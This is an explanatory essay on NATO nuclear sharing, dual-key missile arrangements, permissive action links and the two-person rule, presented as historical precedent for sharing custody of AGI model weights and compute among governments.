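# NATO nuclear sharing, permissive action links and other precedents for shared custody of AGI

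## What does it mean to share custody of something dangerous or valuable?

In shared custody, two or more parties, usually governments, divide possession of an asset or power over its use so that none of them has all of it. Governments have tried this most often with nuclear weapons. In 1943 Britain and the United States agreed not to use the atomic bomb against a third country without each other's consent. Since then states have divided authority over warheads, missiles, reactor fuel, particle accelerators and communications satellites, with mixed results.

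People who study AI governance have recently taken an interest in this history. Some of them expect a single project to pull far ahead of its rivals in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do. Whoever ran that project would hold the model weights (the numbers, stored in files, that make up a trained AI model) and the compute (the chips and data centres that train and run it), and could use the system without anyone else's consent. Other governments would want some share in it, and the best-documented attempts at that kind of sharing come from the nuclear age. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. She concluded that the history is useful mostly as a source of concepts, warnings and ambitious ideas, even where the two technologies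 differ.

### A bomb on an allied runway

Majnemer (2025), in the *Texas National Security Review*, puts the number of American B61 nuclear bombs in Europe at about 100. The bombs, which are dropped from aircraft, are spread over Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, all members of the NATO military alliance. At the air base in Belgium, the runway and the fighters are Belgian, as are the pilots, who have trained to drop the bombs. Americans guard the bombs, and in a war they would release them to the Belgians only on orders from Washington. Whether the two countries "share" the weapons depends on which of five things the word means: possessing them, deciding to use them, blocking their use, knowing how they work, or profiting from them.

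Custody is physical possession of an asset, with the duty to guard it. The United States alone possesses the weapons discussed here. The duty covers more than protection. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), the committee that linked the armed forces to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission listed six tasks under custody in May 1948: accounting for weapons and their parts, protecting them in storage, inspecting them, repairing them, making them available for training, and letting scientists study them to improve the design.

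The custodian may do only a small part of this work. At one American storage site around 1950, the Commission had formal custody of the weapons but only eleven staff, while about 500 military personnel maintained and protected them. The custodian may also be separate from the party that would fire the weapons. As late as January 1969, National Guard troops, who served the individual American states, manned more than half of the active air-defence units in the continental United States. Some of their missiles had nuclear warheads. The Guardsmen could not have custody of these because they were not employees of the Department of Defense, so a separate federal detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warheads. The work is divided in the same way at the Belgian runway, but between two countries.

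Deciding is a separate power. Control is the power to decide whether anyone uses an asset, and it comes in two forms: positive control makes use happen, and negative control prevents it. Only the United States has positive control over the bomb in Belgium, as Majnemer notes, because a Belgian crew can deliver it only after an American authorisation and release. (American military manuals also speak of "positive control", but they mean something looser, closer to secure command in general. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear weapons, uses the phrase that way.)

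Belgium may have a veto, which is one party's power to block a decision by law, by vote or by physical means. The Belgian government could order its pilot not to fly, which would keep a Belgian aircraft from delivering the bomb. The order would not stop American crews from carrying bombs from bases elsewhere in Europe. Majnemer asks whether the allies' power to refuse amounts to real negative control once an American president has authorized a weapon's use. The answer depends on the details of the dual-key system, in which two governments must act before anyone can use a weapon.

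The United States can veto Belgian use of the bomb through a coded lock as well as through its guards. The lock, called a permissive action link (PAL), keeps the weapon inoperable until someone enters the right code. Feaver (2017), a political scientist, describes the effect as making the weapon inert to a thief or anyone else without proper authorisation. A mutinous unit could therefore possess the bomb without controlling it, because the unit could not set it off without defeating the lock.

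Consultation is weaker than a veto. It gives a party the right to be heard before a decision, but not the power to block it. Official language tends to blur the two. A NATO factsheet from February 2022 states that a nuclear mission can go ahead only with explicit political approval from the Nuclear Planning Group, the body in which allied governments settle nuclear policy, and authorisation from the US President and the British Prime Minister. Taken literally, that gives the Group a veto. But the same factsheet calls the Group a forum for "consultation, collective decision-making, and political control", which are three different powers. It also does not explain what would stop a US president from going ahead without the Group's approval, given that the bombs and the codes would still be American.

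Knowledge can be divided more finely. Belgian crews must know how to load the bomb, carry it and release it over a target. They do not need to know how the warhead works inside, and American law restricts what they can be told about it.

The last element is profit, which for Belgium means protection. A potential attacker must take into account the nuclear weapons on allied soil, and the Belgian government has a voice in alliance policy that it might otherwise lack. Belgium also bears part of the risk, since the base is an obvious target. NATO describes the arrangement as sharing the mission and the political responsibility, and denies that it is "the sharing of nuclear weapons". As far as custody goes, that is correct. In the civilian cases, the benefits include electricity, scientific results and returns on investment, which the parties can often divide without dividing anything else.

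### The price of a second key

Giving a second party a say over a weapon has a drawback, which stems from what specialists in nuclear command call the "always/never dilemma". As Arceneaux (2023) explains in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, nuclear weapons should always launch when ordered and never without proper authorisation, but steps that serve one aim tend to damage the other. If leaders let field commanders launch early in a crisis, they get a quick response but run a greater risk of an unwanted launch. Adding layers of approval reduces that risk but gives an enemy more time to destroy the weapons, or kill the leaders, before the order gets through. An ally's veto is one more layer, so it makes a rash launch less likely but also gives the enemy another government it could intimidate or cut off to prevent a launch.

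American officers raised this objection in 1948 against sharing custody with their own civilians. A memorandum drafted by General Kenneth Nichols, reproduced in the Department of Defense's history, warned against any case where "a single function is to be controlled by two masters". Nichols expected failure to come more from confusion than from bad faith. That summer President Truman refused to transfer the stockpile to the military. He wanted atomic energy in civilian hands, and he thought custody was too closely tied to weapons research to separate the two. The armed forces did not get full custody of the weapons at their own sites until 1959. Divided custody therefore lasted more than a decade, but it faced an easy test because no president ordered a nuclear strike in those years.

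How much a party can demand for accepting such limits depends on its outside option, meaning what it could do if it left the arrangement or never joined. France used its outside option by building its own bomb, and it is the only NATO member that does not sit on the Nuclear Planning Group. NATO credits nuclear sharing with helping to prevent further proliferation in Europe. NATO has an interest in defending its own policy, but the reasoning is sound, because an ally that could build a bomb can ask for something in return for agreeing not to, while one that couldn't has to rely on goodwill or on other contributions, such as airfields.

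### Two legal limits

U.S. law and an international treaty set the limits in the nuclear cases. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which came before the treaty, made it unlawful to transfer or acquire an atomic weapon without the Atomic Energy Commission's authorisation, and specified that nothing in that section permitted export. The Commission could not distribute fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) to any foreign government. It also could not exchange information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. These rules shut out Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb.

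Congress did allow one exception. Under section 8, any later treaty that the Senate approved, or international agreement that Congress approved, would override any conflicting parts of the Act. In 1946 there was still some hope of placing atomic energy under an international authority.

When that hope had gone, Congress rewrote the law in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and loosened it in 1958. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* still makes it a crime to transfer, receive or possess an atomic weapon, except as section 91 of the Act allows. Since 1958 that section has let the President send an ally military reactors, the material to run them, and non-nuclear parts of weapon systems, so long as the parts would not contribute significantly to the ally's ability to make a weapon. Non-nuclear parts of the weapons themselves, and nuclear material for use in weapons, may go only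 to a country that has already made "substantial progress" in developing its own weapons. The list does not include complete weapons.

Section 144 of the Act applies the same pattern to information. The President may approve sharing what an ally needs to develop defence plans, train its personnel, assess an enemy's nuclear capabilities, and build aircraft or missiles that can carry American warheads. An ally may receive data for improving its own bomb design only if it has already made substantial progress in developing nuclear weapons. In each case the ally must be contributing materially to the common defence, and the President must find that the exchange poses no unreasonable risk.

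These provisions largely explain the scene on the runway. Belgium can own the aircraft, fit it to carry the bomb and train the pilot, but it cannot own the bomb, so Americans have to guard it, whatever NATO might prefer. The "substantial progress" clause also gave Britain, which had tested its own bomb in 1952, a status that no non-nuclear ally could reach. Congress was in effect rewarding countries for having an outside option, because a country that had gone some way towards its own bomb could get help improving it.

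The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. In Article I, each nuclear-weapon state agrees not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly, and not to help any non-nuclear state make or acquire them (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). In Article II, each non-nuclear state agrees not to receive such a transfer, and not to make or acquire the weapons by other means. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China can ever qualify.

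The treaty's ban on transferring nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever" covers alliances and international bodies as well as states, so later arrangements could not avoid it by handing a warhead to a committee. The treaty also forbids transferring "control" of the weapons, but it defines neither "control" nor "transfer". It therefore leaves unclear whether negative control, training or a seat on a planning group is allowed. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2026) shows that this is why states still dispute whether NATO's practice breaches the treaty.

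The two limits also differ in who can lift them. Congress can change American law by itself, as it did in 1958. Amending the NPT takes a majority of all its parties, including every nuclear-weapon state. Leaving is much easier, because Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The treaty therefore limits a member's outside option but does not eliminate it.

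### The cases

NATO's dual-key system, which dates from the late 1950s, kept warheads in American custody and put the aircraft or missiles that would carry them in allied hands. In the early 1960s the United States began to install permissive action links (PALs). Together with the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to be present and act together for any access or critical step, PALs made control depend partly on locks and drills instead of agreements between governments. The Multilateral Force, an American proposal from the same years, would have put nuclear missiles on ships that several NATO countries owned and crewed together. Its failure cleared the way for the Nuclear Planning Group. Britain gained a veto over American use of the bomb in 1943 and later armed its own submarines with American missiles.

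Other cases concern material and machines. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international authority control of the world's dangerous nuclear activities. Euratom, the European atomic energy community, later took on the far more modest role of legally owning fissile material in its member states. Several states have funded and governed CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, as a consortium since 1954. The seven partners in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, supply much of the reactor as finished components instead of cash. Intelsat, which began in 1964 as a jointly owned satellite network, weighted its members' votes by their investment, and the members argued mainly about money and American dominance.

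## How did NATO's dual-key system work, and who really controlled the weapons?

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, showing that it had a rocket powerful enough to reach the United States. NATO's heads of government met in Paris that December and decided to keep stocks of American nuclear warheads in Europe. They wanted the warheads to be "readily available for the defense of the Allies in case of need", according to a communiqué quoted in the Department of Defense's custody history. The Americans also meant to keep custody of the warheads, as their law required. These aims were hard to reconcile, because an allied pilot who can take off with a bomb within fifteen minutes very nearly has custody of it already.

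The month before, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, had worked out who would do what. Americans would hold and maintain the warheads. The host country would build the storage sites, guard them against saboteurs and enemy troops, and house the Americans.

Each host government signed a vague stockpile agreement with Washington. Under the typical clause, quoted in a State Department paper of 28 February 1961, custody "will be the responsibility of the United States", which would assign personnel to West Germany for the purpose. The clause did not specify how the Americans would exercise custody, and the agreements did not oblige them to hand over a weapon at any particular time. The armed services then settled practical details, such as when crews could fit a warhead to a missile, in separate technical arrangements with their allied counterparts.

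At the base, an American custodial unit followed a rule that nobody should be able to get a weapon, or information about one, without authorisation except by force. This was a low standard. A locked bunker with a guard detachment met it, and arguably one armed man standing beside an aircraft did too.

If the President authorised the use of nuclear weapons, the order would go to General Lauris Norstad, who was both NATO's supreme commander in Europe and the commander of American forces there. In his American role he would tell the custodial units to release the weapons, and in his NATO role he would direct the allied forces that fired them. *General Norstad's Visit to Volkel Air Force Base, The Netherlands* (1961) reports that when he visited the Dutch base in March 1961, he stressed that alert messages would arrive through a NATO channel, not a national one. The Dutch government could still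 have forbidden its pilots to fly, but only by interrupting a chain of command that bypassed its own.

### What the custodian kept

The Americans controlled slower weapons well by holding back a part. With the Honest John, a short-range artillery rocket, the warhead was normally stored apart from the rocket. In a crisis the American commander could let crews join the two, but the warhead could not detonate without the nuclear capsule or, in later designs, the arming plug, which the American custodian still held. He would insert the part only after receiving and checking an order to fire. An allied battery that wanted to fire on its own would have had to take it from him.

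This was harder with weapons that had to be ready all the time. Nike Hercules, an anti-aircraft missile, was useless unless some missiles already stood on their launchers with warheads attached. The custodians therefore kept the arming plug and the rocket motor igniters, and controlled the firing console.

For the intermediate-range Thor and Jupiter missiles, the Pentagon abandoned the idea of withholding a part, arguing that removing one would slow the launch too much and might make the system less safe. American custody of the warheads would instead depend on the agreement between the governments and on the custodian's control over the final moment of launch.

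### Two keys for Thor

The deployment of Thor missiles in Britain is the best-documented dual-key arrangement. Britain signed the agreement for the missiles in February 1958. Washington had proposed American crews, but the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom* explains that this did not suit a British government under political pressure at home. Instead, Royal Air Force (RAF) crews operated the missiles and American officers controlled the warheads.

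*The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) reconstructs the arrangement from archives and RAF officers' recollections. The 60 missiles each had a range of 1,500 miles and a 1.44-megaton warhead. The agreement made launching them "a matter for joint decision by the two governments". British ministers had wanted something more tangible, partly because the Labour opposition was attacking them over American nuclear operations in Britain. During the negotiations, the ministers asked for a paragraph that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over missiles on American bases. The two-key procedure appeared in a draft technical agreement in January 1958.

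A launch took about fifteen minutes. The crew checked the equipment and targeting data, rolled back the missile's shelter and raised the missile upright. They loaded the fuel and liquid oxygen and switched the missile to its own power supply. Then, once authenticated launch codes had arrived, an RAF officer and an American officer turned their keys. The British key started the launch and the American key armed the warhead. The crew could also hold the missile upright and unfuelled, eight minutes from launch, or fuelled, two minutes from launch. They could keep it fuelled for no more than two hours, because the liquid oxygen froze some of the components.

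Separate orders and a locked safe were meant to stop one side from using both keys. The American officer got his orders through the US Strategic Air Command and the British officer through the RAF's Bomber Command, and the Americans normally kept their key in the safe. But the warhead had no coded lock, then or later, and the key mechanism had flaws. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, after which the manufacturer and the US Air Force modified all the missiles. Another launch officer told Twigge and Scott that working out how to get round the dual-key system was "a game we all played", apparently to find weaknesses rather than exploit them.

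Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that a British crew could have armed its missiles in a crisis without American consent. They find it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British, because the RAF did everything in the launch except the part assigned to one American officer. The American veto depended on that officer and his key, so Britain had the firmer veto even though it was the junior partner.

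At first the two governments expected to store the warheads centrally and fit them only in a crisis. Fitting them would have taken 57 hours if they were stored at Lakenheath, a base in eastern England, or 24 hours if they were at the main missile bases. British intelligence then estimated that Britain might get only 24 hours' strategic warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and Senator Stuart Symington, who had been briefed on the delay, threatened to complain to Congress. In May 1960 the two governments decided to keep the warheads permanently on the missiles, which made a launch possible in fifteen minutes.

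The decision broke a 1958 assurance to Congress from Pentagon officials that they would keep the nuclear parts of weapons separate from the aircraft or missiles that carried them. In May 1960 Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, wrote to the Secretary of State that holding one of two firing keys could not amount to exclusive custody. If it did, he argued, the ally with the other key "likewise can claim exclusive custody". The Pentagon conceded that the two keys gave joint control of the missile, but maintained that the American officer's power to stop a launch gave the United States full possession of the warhead. Anderson had the better argument, because Britain could also stop a launch, so that power cannot show who possessed the warhead.

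### Jupiters and alert aircraft

The United States placed 30 Jupiter missiles in Italy and 15 in Turkey. These also used the two-key system, but they were under Norstad's NATO command, whereas the Thors were under Bomber Command and the Strategic Air Command. The host governments wanted a say in how the weapons were used. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive, a Washington research group, show that Italy sought "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory.

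The dual-key arrangement was loosest for aircraft. In January 1960 Norstad decided to put some allied strike squadrons on Quick Reaction Alert, and the procedure was in effect by July. Two aircraft in each of these squadrons stood ready to leave within fifteen minutes with complete American bombs already attached. The instructions required an American custodian to keep the bombs under his control until Norstad released them, but the aircraft had no second key. If a pilot started his engine without orders, the custodian would have had to stop him with the weapon he was carrying.

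American officials disagreed about when American custody ended. Anderson thought custody became joint as soon as anyone loaded an American bomb onto an allied aircraft, and that Congress would have to change the law to allow this. Representative Chet Holifield, who later succeeded him as chairman, accepted that a guard beside a parked aircraft was almost as good as a guard outside a bunker, but he had no doubt that custody was gone "after the wheels are up". The State and Defense Departments held that custody continued even after take-off if an attack was imminent and the pilot was flying under strict rules.

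This last point mattered because the Pentagon wanted to put Genie, an air-to-air rocket with a nuclear warhead, on British interceptors. The interceptors could have flown with the warheads before any shooting started. The committee objected strongly, and the plan ran out of money in the summer of 1960.

### The inspection of late 1960

The committee had good reason to be suspicious. Its members learned about the two-key system only by asking, according to James Ramey, a member of its staff (*The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*). The Pentagon kept the system classified as secret even after letting newspaper correspondents photograph it at a Thor base in England. According to Time, the pictures, which startled readers in London and Paris, showed an American major with the keys hanging from his neck, and a switch with two positions, marked War and Peace.

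In November and December 1960 a subcommittee under Holifield inspected 15 nuclear weapon sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, accompanied by Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. At one air base Agnew saw fighter-bombers with German markings and American nuclear bombs, guarded by a young American soldier. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) summarises a film in which Agnew recalled, years later, asking the sentry what he would do if the German pilots ran out to take off without authorisation. The soldier did not know, so Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs "and don't worry about it."

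A published account quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos* describes the exact details of the story as hazy and places similar scenes in both Germany and Turkey. In The National Interest's *When to Shoot a Nuclear Bomb With Your Gun*, Agnew calls what he saw a "token custodial arrangement". The dialogue may have been embellished in retelling, but the subcommittee reached much the same view of the arrangement at the time.

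Its report concluded that the State and Defense Departments had failed to comply with the intent of the Atomic Energy Act. The law forbade any foreign government to possess an American atomic weapon, and the members doubted that the "limited possession" American guards had over bombs on alert aircraft, or warheads on missiles, was consistent with it. They also objected that officials had made many of the arrangements in secret agreements that never went to Congress, including stockpile agreements with countries that had no approved agreement for cooperation. They asked the government either to stop the alert practices or to openly propose changing the law, and they wanted a coded lock on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

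In a summary written early in 1961, the State Department responded coolly, saying that members of the committee had found "what many of them hoped to find", namely support for views they already held. That is a fair warning, since the committee was fighting for its own authority, but the department was in a poor position to contradict it. In the paper of 28 February 1961, department officials admitted that until very recently the Pentagon had given them no details of how custody worked at the sites. They had sent a man to inspect the sites the previous summer, but he got only as far as Paris, where Norstad objected to the inspection. The department received copies of the technical agreements only on 30 January 1961, after it had already assured the Soviet Union in writing that the United States kept exclusive custody.

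The department's officials now wanted to visit the sites regularly. They expected the military to press constantly for more readiness. They also thought that once the government accepted fitting warheads in peacetime, nobody could judge a particular arrangement without seeing it.

### What did Eisenhower intend?

Historians disagree about why the US government let its custody of the weapons become so weak when American law required that custody to be exclusive. Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A Constructed Peace* (1999) that President Eisenhower intended this. In his account, Eisenhower wanted Western Europe to become able to defend itself so that American troops could eventually go home, and he thought this required nuclear weapons that the Europeans effectively controlled. Congress would not let him hand the weapons over, so he let American custody become a formality.

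A good deal of evidence fits the view that the administration did not sincerely want exclusive custody. In July 1957 Secretary of State Dulles disclosed that the government was studying whether to transfer custody of the European stockpile to NATO itself. The Pentagon said the system was meant to let allies use American weapons in time, with essentially the same readiness as American forces. When the committee asked for a law that would settle whether joint possession was allowed, the administration refused, saying it would limit American freedom of action. It could instead have used such a law to enforce exclusive custody.

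Other accounts attribute the loose custody to haste. NATO made its decision in the shock after Sputnik, and the United States sold allies aircraft and missiles before anyone had settled the terms for supplying warheads. Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy secretary of defense, conceded in May 1962 that this was "putting the cart before the horse" (*White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962)). Custody rules varied by weapon because the military commands wrote them to suit each weapon's reaction time. The Pentagon set no minimum standard for quick-reaction weapons, and several arrangements went ahead without the specific approval of the Secretary of Defense. The Americans also did not consistently act as if they wanted their allies to have independent use of the weapons. The subcommittee found that allied crews were getting little or no classified weapons information,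 even where an agreement allowed it and Washington had already given it to their superiors.

Alberque (2026), in *The History, Law and Governance of NATO Nuclear Sharing*, interprets the same system as a deliberate effort to keep allies away from the warheads except in war and to comply with American law. This fits the stockpile agreements and the arming plugs well, but it is much harder to reconcile with the alert aircraft, where the problem was that allies had access to the warheads in peacetime.

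Trachtenberg's account of Eisenhower's wishes explains why nobody at the top tightened the rules after Congress complained. It does not require Eisenhower to have approved each arrangement at the bases, and the documents suggest he did not. Most plausibly, he was content for allies to come close to having the weapons, and Norstad and the services, who cared about reaction time, decided how close. The State Department's ignorance does not settle whether sharing was the President's policy, though, because a secret policy would also have been kept from the department.

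### The Jupiter order

Kennedy wanted firmer control of the weapons. According to the National Security Archive, he wondered whether the arrangements "actually conformed to law", and he stopped sending further warheads for allied forces until there were plans for coded locks. In the spring of 1962, before the locks were in place, he let the shipments resume, which would raise the total for allied forces from about 500 warheads to roughly 1,580. At the May briefing, Gilpatric told the committee that the Jupiters would get the locks first, and that work could begin that summer and finish by the end of the year or the following autumn.

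In September 1962, General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still assured the White House that "administrative and physical safeguards" prevented anyone from using an American weapon in Europe until the President had authorised it (Lemnitzer, 1962, *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas*).

A month later the Cuban missile crisis tested that assurance. When Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was putting missiles into Cuba, he remarked that it was as if the United States had suddenly put missiles into Turkey, and an adviser reminded him that it had. The Jupiters there still had no coded locks. Kennedy feared that if the Soviet Union attacked them in retaliation for American action against Cuba, someone at the sites might fire back without asking Washington. The Joint Chiefs thought their standing instructions already covered this,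 but he insisted on a new order. On 22 October the Chiefs told the American command in Europe that, as Agnew had advised the sentry, the custodians must destroy or disable the missiles if anyone tried to fire them without the President's explicit permission.

The allies were no better informed about each other's weapons. On 28 October the British prime minister's private secretary asked the White House whether Turks or Americans manned the missiles in Turkey, and whether they belonged to NATO's forces. In Britain, the head of Bomber Command had brought 59 of the 60 Thors to fifteen minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. Twigge and Scott cite the political scientist Scott Sagan, who found no sign in the available records that senior officials in Washington knew Britain's nuclear forces were on higher alert.

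## What did permissive action links and the two-person rule add?

The custodians in Turkey needed orders to wreck their own missiles because the coded locks that Kennedy had ordered four months earlier had not arrived. He ordered the locks on 6 June 1962 in National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, explained the reasoning in a memo of 29 May, which is attached to the order.

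Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, from easiest to hardest. It might stop a disturbed individual from setting off a weapon, satisfy the legal and political requirement that the United States keep control, prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle, or make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it.

He thought existing precautions already gave some protection against a disturbed individual. Full protection against seizure would not be possible until engineers could build weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock. He left the legal requirement out of his review and asked what the best available hardware could do and how soon, rather than designing a programme around any one aim.

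In a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that September, Holifield told General Lemnitzer that the Atomic Energy Act never used the word "custody", only "transfer" and "possession". A lock could not settle the committee's old complaint about possession, because the ally still holds the bomb even if it cannot detonate it.

### Five options

The Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, had development models of a lock that it could start producing at once. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical switch with a preset numerical code. Bombs that were hard to modify would instead get, as a stopgap, a mechanical combination lock over the arming plug socket. Custodians would keep the plugs for these bombs, and for short-range weapons such as Honest John, in self-destruct safes. The programme had nothing for the Davy Crockett,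 a very small nuclear weapon that troops might carry close to the front line.

The options differed mainly in whose weapons would get locks. The White House papers give these dates and costs:

| Option | Weapons covered | Finished by | Total cost | Spending in fiscal 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied alert aircraft (four per squadron) | June 1963 | $2.9 million | $2.9 million |
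| II | All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million | $7.8 million |
| III | All weapons for allied forces, including those British systems | December 1963 | $10.2 million | $8.7 million |
| IV | As III, plus American weapons committed to NATO, except those on American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million | $10.7 million |
| V | As IV, plus those American systems in Britain and naval attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million | $10.7 million |

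Kennedy chose option V. His order does not explain why, but Wiesner had concluded that the programme was cheap enough for the President to decide on policy grounds alone. First-year spending would be the same for options IV and V.

Only those two options put locks on weapons in American hands, and Wiesner had written of unauthorised use by "our own or allied military forces". The documents that the National Security Archive published show that officials worried about an ally seizing a weapon and also about "a psychotic attempt to fire one", which could as easily come from an American soldier.

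Diplomacy was probably another reason to lock American weapons as well as the allies', since locking only the allies' would have shown that Washington distrusted them. Holifield complained at the September hearing that officials from the White House, Defense and State kept raising a principle of "uniformity" in nuclear matters. He said they had recently decided not to give two-stage weapons to allied alert squadrons, and had then taken the same weapons away from American alert units. His committee supported the locks as a way to strengthen American custody, but wanted them used selectively. It thought locks on weapons aboard American ships, which were already wholly in American hands, might cause needless delay. Lemnitzer agreed with him that NATO had never meant to treat every member alike.

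Wiesner's memo left open who would hold the numbers that opened the locks. Any level of command could have them, and if circumstances demanded, the government could release them to the American custodian in the field. The weapons would then return to "the state of readiness and control that exists today". A lock therefore gives the President control only while he or people who answer to him hold the numbers, and a single message to the field can end that control.

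In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top national priority. A memorandum from Kennedy (1963), nine days before his death, approved procedures for writing nuclear safety rules and asked for a summary of those governing the locks. The June 1962 order covered NATO but not the long-range missiles based in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off any decision on the new Minuteman missile until a feasibility report was ready.

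### From combination locks to weapons that disable themselves

Governments have published little about what is inside the locks. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin (2004) collected what a computer-security researcher without a clearance could find, and concluded that he still knew nothing definite about how the locks work inside. The general history of their development is clearer.

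The earliest locks were mechanical and had three digits. Later versions had four, so that two people could each know half of the combination. The first electromechanical switches were for missiles, and crews entered a short numerical code through a portable device that plugged into the weapon. A version for bombs let the crew operate the lock from the cockpit. Its later models limited the number of wrong entries, and later types used six-digit and then twelve-digit codes.

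Newer locks also accept several codes with different effects. One code might unlock a whole group of weapons, so that a headquarters can release them with a single transmission. Others disable the weapon, change its code, or give a realistic response in an exercise without unlocking the weapon.

The limit on wrong entries matters more than the length of the code. Six digits allow a million codes. If a lock allowed, say, ten attempts before disabling the weapon, a thief's chance of guessing correctly would be one in 100,000. Without a limit, he could try every code until one worked.

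Designers worried more about bypass, because a longer code doesn't stop someone who gets around the lock. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who wanted bypass to be as hard as "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". Designers put the switch deep inside the weapon, and on some early models they gave it false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. From 1961, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory worked on a lock that would ruin the weapon if anyone tampered with it, and by 1964 they had shown that it worked. In the most advanced types, too many wrong codes or an attempt at bypass disables the weapon until the factory rebuilds it.

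By the late 1980s, specialists believed that even someone with a stolen weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate it without the code. Outsiders cannot check this belief, and it applies only to the newest locks, which for many years protected a minority of the weapons.

Permissive action links guard against deliberate unauthorized use, while separate devices protect a weapon against accidents. In modern American weapons, a safety switch stays open until it receives a particular electrical pattern that a fire, a crash or a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. The government does not need to keep that pattern secret because the switch guards only against accidents, but it must keep a permissive action link's code secret because someone may deliberately try to defeat the lock.

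The code that unlocks a weapon is also separate from the order to use it. According to Bellovin, the card that an American president carries holds codes that prove who he is, not the codes for the weapons. The unlocking codes are spread fairly widely, in encrypted form, including at air bases. A usable order needs both proof that it comes from the President or someone acting for him and the code that unlocks the weapon.

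### Two people instead of one

A lock does little to prevent misuse by people who legitimately hold the code, maintain the weapon or sit at the launch console. The armed services relied on the two-person rule to guard against that. Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, describes it as two qualified people watching each other whenever they came near nuclear weapons or the equipment that controlled them. Both have to be qualified because someone who does not know the procedure cannot notice a wrong step.

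The two-person rule reduces risk because it fails only if both people go wrong, either by doing something unauthorised or by letting it pass. Suppose each person goes wrong on a given occasion with probability p = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. If their errors are independent, both go wrong with probability p² = 0.00000001, or one in a hundred million, which makes the arrangement ten thousand times safer than relying on one person.

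People who work together are rarely independent, though. They have had the same training and serve under the same commander, and the same forged order could deceive them both. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both go wrong is

P(both) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With ρ = 0.01, a very weak correlation, the second term is about one in a million, a hundred times larger than p², and the total is about the same. This correlation raises the chance that the second person has gone wrong, given that the first has, from 0.01 per cent to about 1 per cent. A force with a million such occasions a year would expect one joint failure a century if the two people's failures were independent, and one a year with this correlation.

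These values are only illustrative, but the formula also shows where effort is most useful. When ρ is much larger than p, the risk is roughly ρ times p. Better screening that halves p then halves the risk, whereas it would cut the risk to a quarter if the two people were independent. Choosing people who answer to different organisations lowers ρ directly. The Thor missiles in Britain had this advantage as a side effect of politics, since the two officers with keys took their orders from different governments.

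The two-person rule also gives no protection when both people collude. Blair told Burr that two Minuteman crew members could have composed a valid launch order and sent it to the entire strategic missile force. The rule does not restrain a government either. If an allied government orders two of its airmen to load a bomb, neither has any reason to stop the other. The lock addressed that problem better because only Americans had the code.

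### The cost in readiness

Requiring a second person and a code also makes a valid order more likely to fail, which is the trade-off in the always/never dilemma. Suppose that in a war each operator is dead, absent or unwilling with probability 0.01. A single operator then fails to carry out a valid order 1 per cent of the time. If two must act, the failure rate is 1 − 0.99², or about 2 per cent. If the code must also come from a distant headquarters, and gets through with probability 0.95, the failure rate rises to 1 − (0.99² × 0.95), or about 7 per cent.

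A third operator eases the conflict between having enough people available and guarding against one who goes wrong. If any two of the three can act, and their failures are independent, the chance of having too few available is about 0.03 per cent, lower than for a single operator. The chance that at least two go wrong is about three in a hundred million. The arrangement requires an extra trained person at every post. These figures also overstate its benefit under attack, because three people in one bunker are likely to die together.

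American commanders still try to measure the "always" side. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* examines a Strategic Command instruction that calls for regular tests of how likely crews are to receive a valid order and do everything needed to commit a weapon. The institute notes that the military does not combine this figure with its estimates of weapon reliability, so the overall probability that an order would produce its intended result is unknown.

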